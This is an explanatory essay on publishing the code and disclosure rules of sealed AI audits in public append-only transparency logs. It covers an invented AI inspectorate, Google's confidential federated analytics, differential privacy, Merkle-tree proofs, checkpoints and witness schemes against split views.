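# Public append-only logs of audit code and disclosure rules

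## Why publish the rules of an audit

In an audit of an AI developer, an outside party, such as a regulator or a testing institute, examines whether the developer's systems and conduct meet some standard. Much of the evidence is private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a developer has reason to withhold: the weights of a model (the numbers that make up the trained system, which for leading commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to produce), training data that may include users' own material, and details of safeguards that an attacker could study. The auditor also has to keep some things private, above all the test questions, because a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass.

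In a sealed audit, the two sides put the private data and a checking program into a computer that neither can look into, and only the program's answers come out. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares this with sending human inspectors. An inspector sees more than the job requires and remembers it afterwards, whereas both sides can read every byte of a program beforehand and check that it doesn't keep or transmit anything extra.

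A sealed inspection gives more power to whoever writes its rules. An ordinary inspection depends a good deal on what the inspector happens to notice on the day, but a sealed one depends almost entirely on what the rules allow: which questions the program may answer, how precisely, and who gets the answers. The person who writes them can learn a great deal even while the data stays sealed.

Limiting an audit to narrow questions protects private data less than it seems to. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a prototype in which a language model inside a sealed machine reads a company's private files and may return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Someone could still extract a 256-bit secret key from those files with 256 questions, by asking whether the first bit is 1, then the second, and so on. Rowstron therefore lets the owner of the data cap the number of questions.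 Each of the four possible answers carries at most two bits, so a session capped at 40 questions can leak no more than 80 bits, which is too few to steal the key. The cap does much less to limit the harm from a single question on a damaging subject. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues give the example of a treaty inspector who uses a secret test to find out whether another state's military AI can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. One answer would expose a weakness. They conclude that somebody has to check the tests as well, which raises the question of who checks the checkers, and they leave a full solution to others.

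Current designs rely on the two parties to check each other. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which code runs only after both sides have approved it, and the two sides decide together who receives the result. This works well between equals who can each walk away, but less well when one side is a regulator that the other cannot refuse. It offers nothing to outsiders, such as the users whose records the program reads or the citizens the regulator acts for. They do not see the original questions and have no way to notice if the questions change. Publishing every version of the rules in a record that nobody can later rewrite would let them see the rules and how they have changed.

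### The vocabulary of a sealed audit

The *rule-setter* is the person or body that decides which questions an audit answers and who receives the answers. It may be a regulator, a treaty organisation, a standards body or the audited company itself, and it need not own the computer. The *audit code* is the program that runs on the private data and produces the answers. The *query set* is the full list of questions that the audit code may answer. A *disclosure rule* sets which answers leave the sealed computer, in what detail and to whom. It matters as much as the query set because two audits can count the same thing but disclose different amounts of detail. A regulator might receive only "more than a thousand" from one audit, while the other publishes exact figures for each city.

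A *scope change* is any change, whatever its size, that lets an audit reveal more, about more people or firms, or to more recipients. Lowering a threshold from 1,000 to 100 can widen the scope considerably, while rewriting half the program to make it run faster may not change it.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's *digest*. SHA-256, the function Rowstron uses, produces a 256-bit digest whether the file is a sentence or an entire software library. The same file always gives the same digest, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same digest. Anyone who recorded a file's digest in March can therefore check in June whether the file has changed, but cannot work out its contents from the digest.

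The signer of a file creates a *digital signature* with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show that the file is truthful or that the right person had the key.

A *sealed computing environment* uses both, as Trask and colleagues describe. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, the chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public key. When a sealed session starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the program holds in memory, so even the machine's owner, with physical access, finds only scrambled data. The chip also computes a digest of the software it has loaded and signs that digest. An outsider can compare the digest in this signed statement, called an *attestation*,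 with that of a program they have read.

Trask and colleagues point out that the protection holds only as long as the chip's secrets do not leak and the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude. It also fails if the program itself copies data out, because the chip will still encrypt the memory and sign the digest without stopping the copying. An attestation identifies the program, but somebody still has to judge whether its queries are acceptable.

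### How far sealed audits have come

Such audits began with small tests. In 2024 OpenMined (a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data the user can't see), the UK's AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic tried the method on GPT-2, an outdated public model, with five rows of test questions. A year later, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran standard benchmarks on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, inside a sealed environment on Amazon's cloud. Sealing the environment roughly doubled the cost of the same work on the same processors, and the model produced 1.84 tokens (fragments of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published in January, still concluded that the technique needed large efficiency gains before anyone could use it on frontier models. In August, Google DeepMind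 announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that outside evaluators had run secret prompts on one of its lighter commercial Gemini models.

The design by Schnabl and colleagues already includes a public log. The sealed machine publishes the audit's result there, together with digests of the model, the audit code and the test data. The auditor shows the actual code and data only to a regulator. A member of the public could use the log to confirm that a given model got a given score on a given audit, but could not tell what the audit tested or whether next year's version is stricter.

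In practice, too, it is undecided who will write the questions. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House committing them to bring in independent external auditors. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the signatories did not settle what those auditors must test or who they will be.

### Where public logs come from

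The idea of a public record that its keeper cannot secretly rewrite comes from web security. When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, it needs evidence that the server belongs to that site. Certificate authorities, companies that browser makers trust, provide this evidence by signing certificates, small files that tie a domain name to a public key. Browsers accept a certificate signed by any trusted authority, so any of these companies could issue a working certificate for google.com, whether or not Google had asked for it.

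In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reports 531 fraudulent certificates, including one that covered every address under google.com, and dates the first traces of the intruder to June. According to Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in, DigiNotar believed at the end of July that it had the intrusion under control. The forged Google certificate came to light only on 28 August, when somebody posted it publicly. By then attackers had used it for weeks to intercept connections between Google and about 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran, and may have read their traffic and passwords. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening and later filed for bankruptcy.

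According to a footnote in *Operation Black Tulip*, a report on the affair by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, an independent auditor examined DigiNotar every year against the European standard for certificate authorities. But nobody outside the company had a list of the certificates that bore its signature. Google had no routine way to find out that a certificate in its name existed, and an Iranian user whose browser accepted it had no reason to be suspicious.

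Certificate Transparency, the system of public certificate logs that followed, supplies that list. Authorities enter the certificates they issue in a *transparency log*, a public list that accepts new entries but whose existing entries cannot be altered or removed without detection. Readers can check this with short mathematical proofs. Domain owners can then watch the log for certificates they never requested. The log shortens the time a forger can go unnoticed, provided somebody reads the entries, but it does not prevent forgery.

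Developers have since applied the method to software releases, where someone might secretly give users an altered program. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* describes several cases. For the programming language Go, a log records a digest for every version of every published package. Anyone can check that no version has a second digest, which would mean that different people had received different code for the same version. Sigstore, a service for signing software, logs signatures so that people can look for ones made in their name without their knowledge. The log for the firmware of the USB Armory, a miniature computer, links each release to its source code and build tools, so anyone can rebuild the firmware and compare it with the release.

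Audit rules partly fit this pattern. The rule-setter issues versions much as an authority issues certificates, and outsiders read the list. But changes to audit rules are harder for readers to assess. Google knows for certain whether it ordered a certificate, and two digests for one version of a package plainly contradict each other. Deciding whether a reworded question lets an audit reveal more than before takes judgement, and no single reader is the obvious person to decide.

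### The example inspectorate

The example inspectorate is an invented AI regulator that can legally audit every large AI developer in its country. It is the rule-setter because it writes the audit code, which runs in a sealed computing environment at each developer and reads the developer's training records, safety test reports and lists of flagged accounts. Version 1 of its rules contains three questions.

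| | Question put to each developer | Form of the answer | Condition for release | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Did any training run exceed 10^26 operations? | Yes or no | None | The inspectorate only |
| Q2 | Did the developer carry out the listed safety tests before release? | Yes or no | None | The inspectorate only |
| Q3 | How many users did the developer flag under a misuse list of 200 entries? | A count | The count is at least 1,000 | The inspectorate only |

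An operation in Q1 is a single arithmetic step, and the total number of operations is a common measure of a training run's scale. Specialists already consider questions like the first two feasible to answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes the result of a specific safety evaluation and a total of training computation below a threshold among the facts that a developer might prove to a regulator without revealing its model. Q3 has a floor of 1,000 because a small count can point to particular people. An inspectorate that receives no number still learns that the count was below 1,000.

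Version 1 is a modest audit, but small changes to its rules would make it more intrusive. If the inspectorate could pick a new threshold for Q1 each time it asked, and a developer's largest run lay between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, ten yes-or-no answers would fix its size to within half a percent, because each answer would halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. The developer may well regard that figure as a trade secret. The floor in Q3 could also fall from 1,000 to 1, or the police could join the inspectorate in the last column. In each case the private records would stay inside the sealed environment, the chip would sign a correct attestation for the new program, and a user with a flagged account would notice nothing.

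Now suppose the inspectorate must enter version 1 and every later version in a transparency log before using it. Can people outside the inspectorate detect a scope change from the log soon enough to object? And what would they still be unable to learn from the log, such as why the misuse list has 200 entries, who asked for each one, and which questions the inspectorate considered and dropped?

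## Deciding what has to go in the log

The inspectorate could widen its audit without changing its table of three questions. When the audit code starts, it also reads settings, lists and perhaps instructions to a language model, all of which affect the answers. The inspectorate can apply the same test to each of these items. If somebody could learn something new by altering an item without changing any log entry, that item belongs in the log.

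### An inventory for the example inspectorate

Ten items meet that test. For each one, the right-hand column gives a change that outsiders would miss if the inspectorate logged only the other nine.

| Item | A change that outsiders would miss |
|---|---|
| Audit code | The program splits the Q3 count by city, although the table still promises a single number |
| Query set | The program accepts questions while it runs, and the inspectorate sends it a fourth |
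| Choice of records | A filter limits Q3 to accounts registered at one university |
| Numeric thresholds | An official edits the floor in a settings file from 1,000 to 1 |
| Reference lists | The misuse list gains entry 201, on advice about organising a strike |
| Model prompts | A model that matches accounts to the list now looks for "mentions weapons" instead of "asks how to build a weapon" |
| Recipients | The police get a copy of every answer |
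| Limits on repeated runs | Q3 runs every hour instead of once a year, so the count shows when each new account was flagged |
| Exemptions | An internal memo lifts the floor in "urgent cases" |
| Revocation list | The inspectorate takes a withdrawn version off the list, which makes it valid again |

The version 1 table covers three of the ten items: the query set, the thresholds and the recipients. It mentions the misuse list but doesn't reproduce it, and it sets no limit on repeated runs.

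Some items do the most damage in combination. Suppose Q3 returns 41,350 with the original misuse list. The inspectorate adds the entry on strikes, runs the question again on the same records, and gets 41,362. The program releases both counts because they are far above the floor of 1,000. But the difference shows that exactly twelve accounts matched the new entry and no other, a count the floor was supposed to hide. A limit on repeated runs would prevent this only if it counted runs under the old and new lists together.

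Revocation is easy to forget because it concerns old rules. Suppose version 3 lowers the floor to 100 for one month during an emergency, and version 4 restores it. A reader who looks at the newest entry sees a strict rule, but the sealed computers may still accept version 3. An expiry date on every entry would remove much of the problem. A Google proposal on Transparency.dev takes a similar approach. A developer signs a statement about a program and records the signature in a public log. The statement is valid for a limited time and makes claims that others could prove false. Under such a scheme, the inspectorate would need a new, visible entry to bring version 3 back.

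Besides a digest of the audit code, outsiders need the source text and a way to confirm that it produces the program with that digest. An ACM Queue article describes a registry for code that runs in sealed environments. The registry's policies can require the provider to deposit build materials outside its control and to make builds reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the source gets the identical program.

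### Google's system for keyboard data

Google's confidential federated analytics is the closest working system to the inspectorate's. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design, and *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Gboard, the Android keyboard app. Google wants Gboard to learn new words that many people type, without learning rare ones that might be surnames or passwords.

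Here, whoever writes the *data access policy* sets the rules. This file lists every processing step an upload may go through, the settings for each step, and how many times it may run. In one of the designers' examples, the first step selects data and the second adds it up with a stated amount of noise, and each may run once. No other program may read the upload.

The system works as follows.

1. The phone stores words its owner has typed that are not in the dictionary.
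2. Google's server sends the phone a query, an access policy, and an attestation from a program called the *ledger*. Despite its name, the ledger is not the public log. It runs in a sealed environment, holds the decryption keys and enforces the policies.
3. The phone checks the attestation. It also checks that the ledger's software and the access policy both appear in Rekor, the public log of the Sigstore project, which a separate non-profit organisation runs. If either is missing, the phone uploads nothing.
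4. The phone encrypts its words with the ledger's public key, ties the policy to the encrypted data so that nobody can swap it later, and uploads both.
5. When a sealed program on Google's servers wants to read the upload, it asks the ledger for the key. The ledger compares the program's digest and settings with the policy, records the use, and releases or withholds the key.
6. The first sealed program limits how many words each phone can contribute and starts adding them up. The second finishes the sum, adds noise and drops every word whose count falls below a threshold. Google's analysts receive only the resulting list.

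An operator can't evade the limit on repeated runs by restarting the ledger, because the ledger keeps its record of past uses together with the keys. Wiping the record this way would also destroy the keys and make the uploads unreadable. Because the limit holds, the software that schedules the work can stay out of the log. Eichner and colleagues require proof only for code that affects privacy, and a scheduler that can't exceed the permitted number of runs doesn't affect it.

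With the new method, Google found 3,600 Indonesian words missing from its dictionary in two days. Its previous method needed weeks and often failed in languages with few users.

Eichner and colleagues also consider a malicious or careless policy author. They write that the privacy guarantees may then be inadequate, but "end users or auditors will be able reliably detect this shortcoming". This claim rests on the design, and adding the public log made it much more plausible. In the simplest version of the system, each phone kept its own record of the policy it had accepted, so a researcher might have had to examine every phone to get the complete set. With Rekor, a researcher can watch for new entries signed with Google's key and see every policy that any phone could accept.

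Anyone who knows the format would notice a missing noise step, a weak privacy setting or a limit of fifty uses instead of one. Somebody still has to look, however, and Google both writes the policies and signs them as acceptable. The designers note that phones could require a second signature from an independent auditor, but their production system didn't do so. This requirement would be a natural addition for the inspectorate, because the sealed computer at each developer could refuse any rule version that lacked a log entry or a second signature.

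### What the noise protects

The noise in step 6 meets a mathematical standard called *differential privacy*. Take two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records, and a program M that computes statistics from them. M is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

No result can be much more likely with Anna's records than without them. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Practical systems usually allow a tiny extra probability, δ, on the right-hand side.

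If an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Anna's phone sent a particular word, no result published at ε = 1 can raise that belief above 73 per cent. The ceiling is 75 per cent at ε = ln 3 (about 1.1), but at ε = 10 it is 99.995 per cent, which is almost no protection. Van Overveldt and Ramage report ε = ln 3 per phone per week for the Gboard system. The previous method guaranteed only ε = 10 per phone per day against a server that looked at individual uploads. These values add up over repeated releases, so a phone that contributed daily could reach ε = 70 in a week.

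To do this, the program caps what each person can add to the total, then adds a random number whose typical size is the cap divided by ε. With a cap of 1 and ε = 1, a count usually changes by one or two, which barely affects a total of 40,000 but obscures a count of one.

The inspectorate's floor of 1,000 also hides small counts but is easier to get around. Eichner and colleagues describe an operator who mixes one real person's data with invented users whose values he knows, then subtracts the invented values. An official who got 1,000 accounts of his own flagged could likewise subtract them from the Q3 result and learn any small count exactly. Noise protects against this because it would hide Anna's record even if every other record were fake.

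### Recorder and the prompt that may change

In October 2025 Google announced a second use of the system, in Recorder, a transcription app for its Pixel phones. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) describe it in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. Google wanted to know what people record, such as notes to themselves, reminders or business meetings. Users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting contribute some of their transcripts in encrypted form. Inside a sealed environment, Gemma 3, a small open model with about four billion parameters, sorts each transcript into a category. A program counts the transcripts in each category and adds noise (ε = 1 in the published example), and Google receives the noisy totals. According to Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a batch can contain up to the order of 100,000 inputs.

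The model's *prompt*, or instructions, determines what Google finds out. Lagzdin and Ramage write that the prompt "can be changed frequently", because the noise protects each user whatever the prompt asks. If a developer wrote a question to single out one person, that person would make no visible difference to the total. Tandon summarizes this on a slide as "Any prompt in DP Histogram out", where DP stands for differential privacy and a histogram is a table of counts.

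The argument holds under conditions that Eichner and colleagues had worked out for secret code in general. The secret code must handle one user's data at a time and produce one output for that user. Otherwise it could copy Anna's record into a thousand outputs, and noise scaled to one record would no longer hide her. The secret code must also keep no memory between users. The Recorder system therefore resets the model after each upload, and the public code around the model has to enforce the reset.

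*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the logged configuration does not contain the prompt. Google supplies the prompt and the model's weights once the sealed program is running. The access policy in the log fixes the program, the values of ε and δ, the noise algorithm, and how often an upload may count towards a result. It omits whatever the system does to each upload before the counting starts, including the model's reading of the transcript. Cheu and colleagues say they left this out deliberately, since Google can prove the privacy guarantee without it. Lagzdin and Ramage point readers to Recorder's configuration in a public code repository, but they claim only that its noise step follows whatever question Google asks. Even if Google published a prompt there, the ledger would not check that the model had received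 it.

The two accounts also differ over what the guarantee covers. Lagzdin and Ramage call it "user-level", while Cheu and colleagues say that the system currently protects a single upload. These guarantees are the same if each user uploads once in the period. If a user makes ten separate uploads at ε = 1 each, the worst-case ε for that person is 10. Cheu and colleagues tell customers who want protection per user per week to plan the upload schedule carefully. A log entry that states ε therefore also has to state what unit it covers and how often a person can contribute more than one.

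Outsiders can therefore use Google's log to confirm a limit on harm to individuals, but not to find out what questions Google asked. If a prompt asked whether the speaker was criticising an employer, and 4,000 of 100,000 recordings matched, Google would learn that figure to within a few recordings. No speaker would be exposed, but outsiders would not know the question had been asked. That may be acceptable when a company studies its own product with data from people who opted in. But an inspectorate has legal powers over people who did not opt in, and citizens have a reason to care what it asks even when the answer identifies nobody.

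Differential privacy is also a poor fit for some of the inspectorate's questions. Q1 and Q2 concern a single developer, and enough noise to protect that developer at ε = 1 would make a yes-or-no answer wrong more than a quarter of the time, which is useless for enforcement. Q3 is better suited because one user among thousands makes little difference to the count. But twelve accounts matched the strike entry, and with noise of one or two the inspectorate would still learn that there were about a dozen, though it could not be sure about any one of them. A logged ε could therefore be a useful addition to the text of the inspectorate's questions, but a poor substitute for it.

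Other systems rely on the prompt to protect privacy. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its chatbot, asks a model to summarise each conversation and leave out private details. *Urania* (2025) points out that the strength of this protection is hard to state formally because it depends on how well the model follows the instruction. Softening the instruction or switching to a weaker model would directly reduce users' privacy, so the log for such a tool needs to include both the instruction and the model. Urania uses differential privacy instead. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026), a Google study that builds on it, says that the guarantee would hold even if the model let private details through.

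### Proposals to log changes in AI systems

Several recent proposals would log the settings of AI systems for reasons other than privacy. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) notes that a company can change how its chatbot answers without changing the model. It can edit the hidden instructions, change which documents the system retrieves, adjust the model's internal activations while it runs, or raise the probability of certain words. Camargo proves that someone who sees only the answers cannot tell this last kind of adjustment from a different model. A finding that "model X is biased" may therefore be about a setting that the company recently changed.

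Camargo proposes that the operator sign every change to these settings and record it in a log that shows tampering. He also sketches a manifest with a separate digest for each part: the weights, the hidden instructions, the retrieval sources, the activation and word-probability adjustments, and the sampling settings. An authorised auditor could then check whether the system on sale is the one that passed the evaluation. The paper is conceptual, with no implementation, and Camargo does not claim that any major provider secretly steers its model in this way.

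His list still improves the inventory. If a language model in the sealed computer matches accounts to the misuse list, the inventory's row for prompts is too short, because any of the parts he lists could raise the count. Separate digests would also help readers more than a single digest of everything, since readers could see that the prompt had changed and the weights had not.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals, a case closer to the inspectorate's. The agency has to keep its scoring criteria secret, or applicants would tailor their proposals to the model. Under Bicakci's scheme, the agency signs a manifest when it adopts its policy and places it in a transparency log. The manifest contains digests of the approved model, the criteria, the prompt template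 and the supporting software. A second log holds a signed record of every evaluation, which links the submitted file and its score to the configuration that produced the score. Applicants could prove that their proposal went through the declared configuration without being able to read that configuration. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency also keeps the manifest, and would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a consortium to hold it.

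A third proposal is that the inspectorate should log each new recipient as a separate change, even when the questions and the code stay the same. The reasoning comes from a German design, discussed on the blog API Evangelist (2026), that uses a transparency log for authorisations between public bodies and companies. Its designers argue that authorities usually obey the law, but that insiders and legal grey areas have led to misconduct in public bodies before, and that an automated system can do more harm faster than paper files could. They therefore want misconduct to be detectable even when the institution that runs the system is responsible for it.

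### Few broad entries or many narrow ones

These systems differ in how much a single entry covers. Recorder's policy covers any prompt, so Google can ask a new question every day without a new entry. Google's policies can also list several versions of a processing pipeline, which lets engineers install a new version without rewriting the policy. Cheu and colleagues say that usually only one version processes the data. An outsider reading such an entry can see every version that might run, but can't tell which one did.

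Broad entries save readers work. According to ACM Queue, only a limited number of organisations will probably audit code, because audits are expensive, though everyone who shares the log benefits from them. If the inspectorate published every typo correction as a new version, the few people able to judge the changes might stop reading.

However, readers must judge a broad entry by the most revealing use it allows. Suppose the inspectorate logged Q1 with "any threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 operations". It could then narrow down the size of a developer's largest training run by repeating the question with different thresholds, even though the range looks like a technical convenience. Recorder's entry is tolerable because ε caps what the worst prompt could reveal about a person. A broad entry from the inspectorate has no such cap, because no comparable number exists for a company's trade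 secrets or for a question that is objectionable in itself.

Narrow entries therefore suit all ten items in the inventory better. Bicakci's separation of the two kinds of record can keep the volume manageable. An inspectorate that audited twelve developers every month would produce 144 run records a year and perhaps five new versions of its rules. The five new versions would be easy to overlook in a single list, so the run records should go elsewhere. They are still worth keeping, because outsiders cannot check the limit on repeated runs without them.

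The inspectorate could also attach a plain, falsifiable claim to each version, as in the scheme on Transparency.dev. The claim might be that no count below 1,000 leaves the sealed computer. Readers short of time could check the claim first and the code afterwards. The claim couldn't replace the narrow entries, because it could stay true while the questions changed completely. For example, Google could give Recorder a new prompt every morning, and both the logged policy and its ε would remain correct.

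## A record that cannot be quietly rewritten

If the inspectorate published its rules on an ordinary web page, it could edit the page later, and a reader without a saved copy would have nothing to compare it with. A saved digest of the whole list would reveal a change, but not whether it was an honest addition or a secret edit, and the reader would have to download the whole list again to check. Transparency logs avoid both problems by computing the digest in stages, in a structure called a *Merkle tree*.

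### Building the tree

To keep the example small, the inspectorate logs four files for each version of its rules. Entries 1 to 4 are version 1's program, query file, misuse list and recipient file. Entries 5 to 8 are version 2's program, query file, recipient file and misuse list.

The log's software computes a digest of each entry. It then joins neighbouring digests in pairs and computes a digest of each pair, so eight digests become four. It repeats this until only one digest, the *root*, remains.

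```
                     root (1–8)
                  /              \
              1–4                  5–8
            /     \              /     \
         1–2       3–4        5–6       7–8
        /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
       1     2   3     4    5     6   7     8
```

Every item in the diagram is a 32-byte digest. If an official changed one comma in entry 3, the digests labelled 3, 3–4, 1–4 and the root would all change.

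Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the current specification for certificate logs, give the exact rules. For an entry d, and for two neighbouring digests L and R,

digest of an entry = HASH(0x00 || d)

digest of a pair = HASH(0x01 || L || R),

where || means "followed by". The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 are labels that stop anyone from passing off a pair of digests as an entry. When the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left half of the tree takes the largest power of two below that number. A tree of seven entries would therefore have 1–4 on the left and 5–7 on the right. Because of this rule, a branch that is full never changes as the log grows.

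### Proving that an entry is there and that the old ones still are

A sealed computer at one of the developers has version 2's query file and the root. To prove that the file is entry 6, the log operator sends it three digests: those of entry 5, the pair 7–8 and the half 1–4. The sealed computer then does four things.

1. It computes the digest of the query file it holds, which should be digest 6.
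2. It joins digests 5 and 6 to get 5–6.
3. It joins 5–6 and 7–8 to get 5–8.
4. It joins 1–4 and 5–8, and compares the result with the root.

The three digests are the *inclusion proof*. If the query file differed from the logged one at all, the last comparison would fail. The operator could fake a match only by finding two different inputs with the same digest, which the hash function makes impractical.

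A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log still begins with the same entries as an older one. A journalist who saved the root when the log had four entries has the digest 1–4. Months later the log has eight entries and a new root. The operator sends her the digest 5–8, and she joins it to her own and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the new log begins with the same four entries as the old one. If the inspectorate had quietly added a 201st item to the old misuse list in the meantime, the new root would depend on a different digest for 1–4, and no value for 5–8 could make her result match.

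The proof is a little longer when the earlier log ended partway through a branch. If the log grows from six entries to eight, the proof consists of the digests for entries 5–6, 7–8 and 1–4. She rebuilds the old root from 5–6 and 1–4, which shows that these two digests belong to the log she saw, and then uses all three to build the new root.

An inclusion proof grows by one digest each time the log doubles in size, so a proof in a log of a million entries needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes. In a simple chain, where each digest covers the one before it, proving an early entry in a log of that size could take 32 megabytes. Certificate logs grow much larger. In late 2026, Geomys' *Tuscolo CT log* listed one log with just over a billion entries, which took up 866 gibibytes on disk. An inclusion proof for any of those entries needs at most 30 digests, or 960 bytes.

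The inspectorate's log would stay far smaller. Ten files per version and five versions a year would add fifty entries annually, so a reader could download the whole log and recompute the root on a laptop. Short proofs are still useful to the sealed computers, which shouldn't have to process the whole history before each audit.

An inclusion proof also doesn't show that a file is the newest of its kind. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* lists this among the remaining gaps in a service he built for looking up people's encryption keys. Version 1's query file will always have a valid inclusion proof, even after the inspectorate has withdrawn it. According to transparency.dev, an ordinary log also gives no proof that a search returned every matching entry, so a monitor has to download the whole log, which is a small burden for the inspectorate's readers.

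### Checkpoints, delays and promises

Both proofs depend on the reader having the right root, so the operator publishes a *checkpoint*, a signed statement of the log's size and root at one moment. Certificate logs call this a signed tree head. In Valsorda's keyserver, it is a short text with the log's name, the number of entries, the root and a signature. Once a reader has a copy, the operator cannot deny having signed it.

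An operator can mislead people with a genuine but outdated checkpoint. The inspectorate could keep giving monitors the checkpoint for four entries while the sealed computers ran version 2. The monitors would check the signature and the entries, find nothing wrong, and never see entries 5 to 8. Valsorda's own monitoring tool had this gap until he added about fifteen lines of code that check the date on outside parties' signatures. The operator also has to sign a new checkpoint at regular intervals, even when nothing has changed, so that an old date is suspicious. Valsorda's server does this daily.

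Laurie and colleagues note that an operator who made a new checkpoint for every request could use it to recognise the reader later. They therefore require each log to declare in advance how many checkpoints it may issue in a given period.

New entries also take time to appear. Certificate authorities don't want to wait for the tree to update, so the log operator immediately returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. Chromium's *Recognized Logs*, a list of the logs that the browser accepts, gives that limit as 24 hours. Browsers accept the promise in place of proof that the certificate is in the log.

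Under the original specification, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), anyone who holds such a promise can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the operator can't supply it, the promise is evidence of misconduct. Until someone does, the browser is relying on the operator's word. To reduce this risk, browser makers often require two or more promises per certificate, according to *Merkle Tree Certificates* (IETF, 2026), a draft for a successor system.

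A one-day grace period would be too long for an audit. If the inspectorate ran Q3 every hour, it could collect 24 answers under a rule that nobody outside could yet read. It also doesn't need a grace period, because it changes its rules only a few times a year and can wait for an entry to appear. Other systems already work without one. The Go Blog describes how Go's software tool checks both an inclusion proof and a consistency proof before it accepts a new package. The sealed computers should make both checks before they accept new rules.

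### When different people see different logs

Neither proof shows that everyone has the same root. An operator working with the inspectorate could create a *split view* by keeping two logs that agree on entries 1 to 5 and differ from entry 6 onwards. The query file might set a floor of 1,000 for Q3 in the public's log and a floor of 1 in the log for the sealed computers. The operator signs the checkpoints of both logs, and both have a valid consistency proof from the four-entry checkpoint, so neither the public nor the sealed computers would detect a problem.

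Laurie and colleagues concede that a misbehaving operator could do this with a certificate log. They don't solve the problem in their specification, and they tell users to treat each log as a trusted third party.

The operator can never merge the two logs again, because no consistency proof connects them. It must maintain both and keep their readers apart indefinitely. If a member of the public and a developer ever compare checkpoints, they will have two signed checkpoints for a log of eight entries, with different roots. Anyone can verify the signatures, so the two checkpoints together prove the fraud.

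The simplest defence is therefore to compare checkpoints. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*, a service that monitors the log of Go packages, lets programmers upload the last checkpoint stored on their computer and checks whether it is consistent with the log the service has seen. This takes one command, but few people are likely to bother. Comparison is more promising for the inspectorate's log, because each developer can see which checkpoint its sealed computer has accepted and has a commercial reason to care. Twelve developers could publish their checkpoints after every audit. This would fail if a developer had privately agreed with the inspectorate to stay quiet, for example in return for an easier audit.

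Another defence is to record every file in two logs run by independent operators, and have the sealed computers require an inclusion proof from each log. A monitor who reads only one log will then see every rule in use, unless that log's operator is cheating.

The third defence is to appoint *witnesses*, independent parties who countersign checkpoints. When the log grows, its operator sends each witness the new checkpoint and a consistency proof from the last one the witness signed. The witness checks the proof, adds a dated signature and replaces its stored checkpoint with the new one. Readers refuse any checkpoint without enough witness signatures. Witnesses do little work because they keep only one checkpoint per log and don't read the entries. As Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out, a witness to a log of firmware can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate.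 Likewise, a witness to the inspectorate's log would countersign a checkpoint even if the log included a rule that sent every answer to the police.

WhatsApp relies on one outside party to check its directory of the public keys that users need to encrypt messages to one another. A false key would let an attacker read those messages. *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, by Meunier and Galicer, describes how the internet company Cloudflare countersigns each new state of the directory. WhatsApp sends a counter, the previous root and the new root. Cloudflare confirms that it has not already signed a different root for that counter, and adds the time. A separate process then checks that the changes between the two states are valid, which ordinary witnesses do not do. A split view would still need the cooperation of only two companies, WhatsApp and Cloudflare.

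### How many witnesses must collude

When a log has several witnesses, a reader can require signatures from a minimum number of them, often written as *k of n*. This protects readers who might be shown different versions of the log only if they rely on overlapping sets of witnesses.

Let n be the number of witnesses. The sealed computers accept a checkpoint with c signatures, and the monitors accept one with m. An honest witness will sign a checkpoint from only one of the two logs, while a dishonest one will sign both. If x witnesses are dishonest, the operator can collect at most (n − x) + 2x signatures, or n + x, and needs c + m. A split view therefore requires

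x ≥ c + m − n.

| Witnesses | Signatures that sealed computers require | Signatures that monitors require | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline before audits stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

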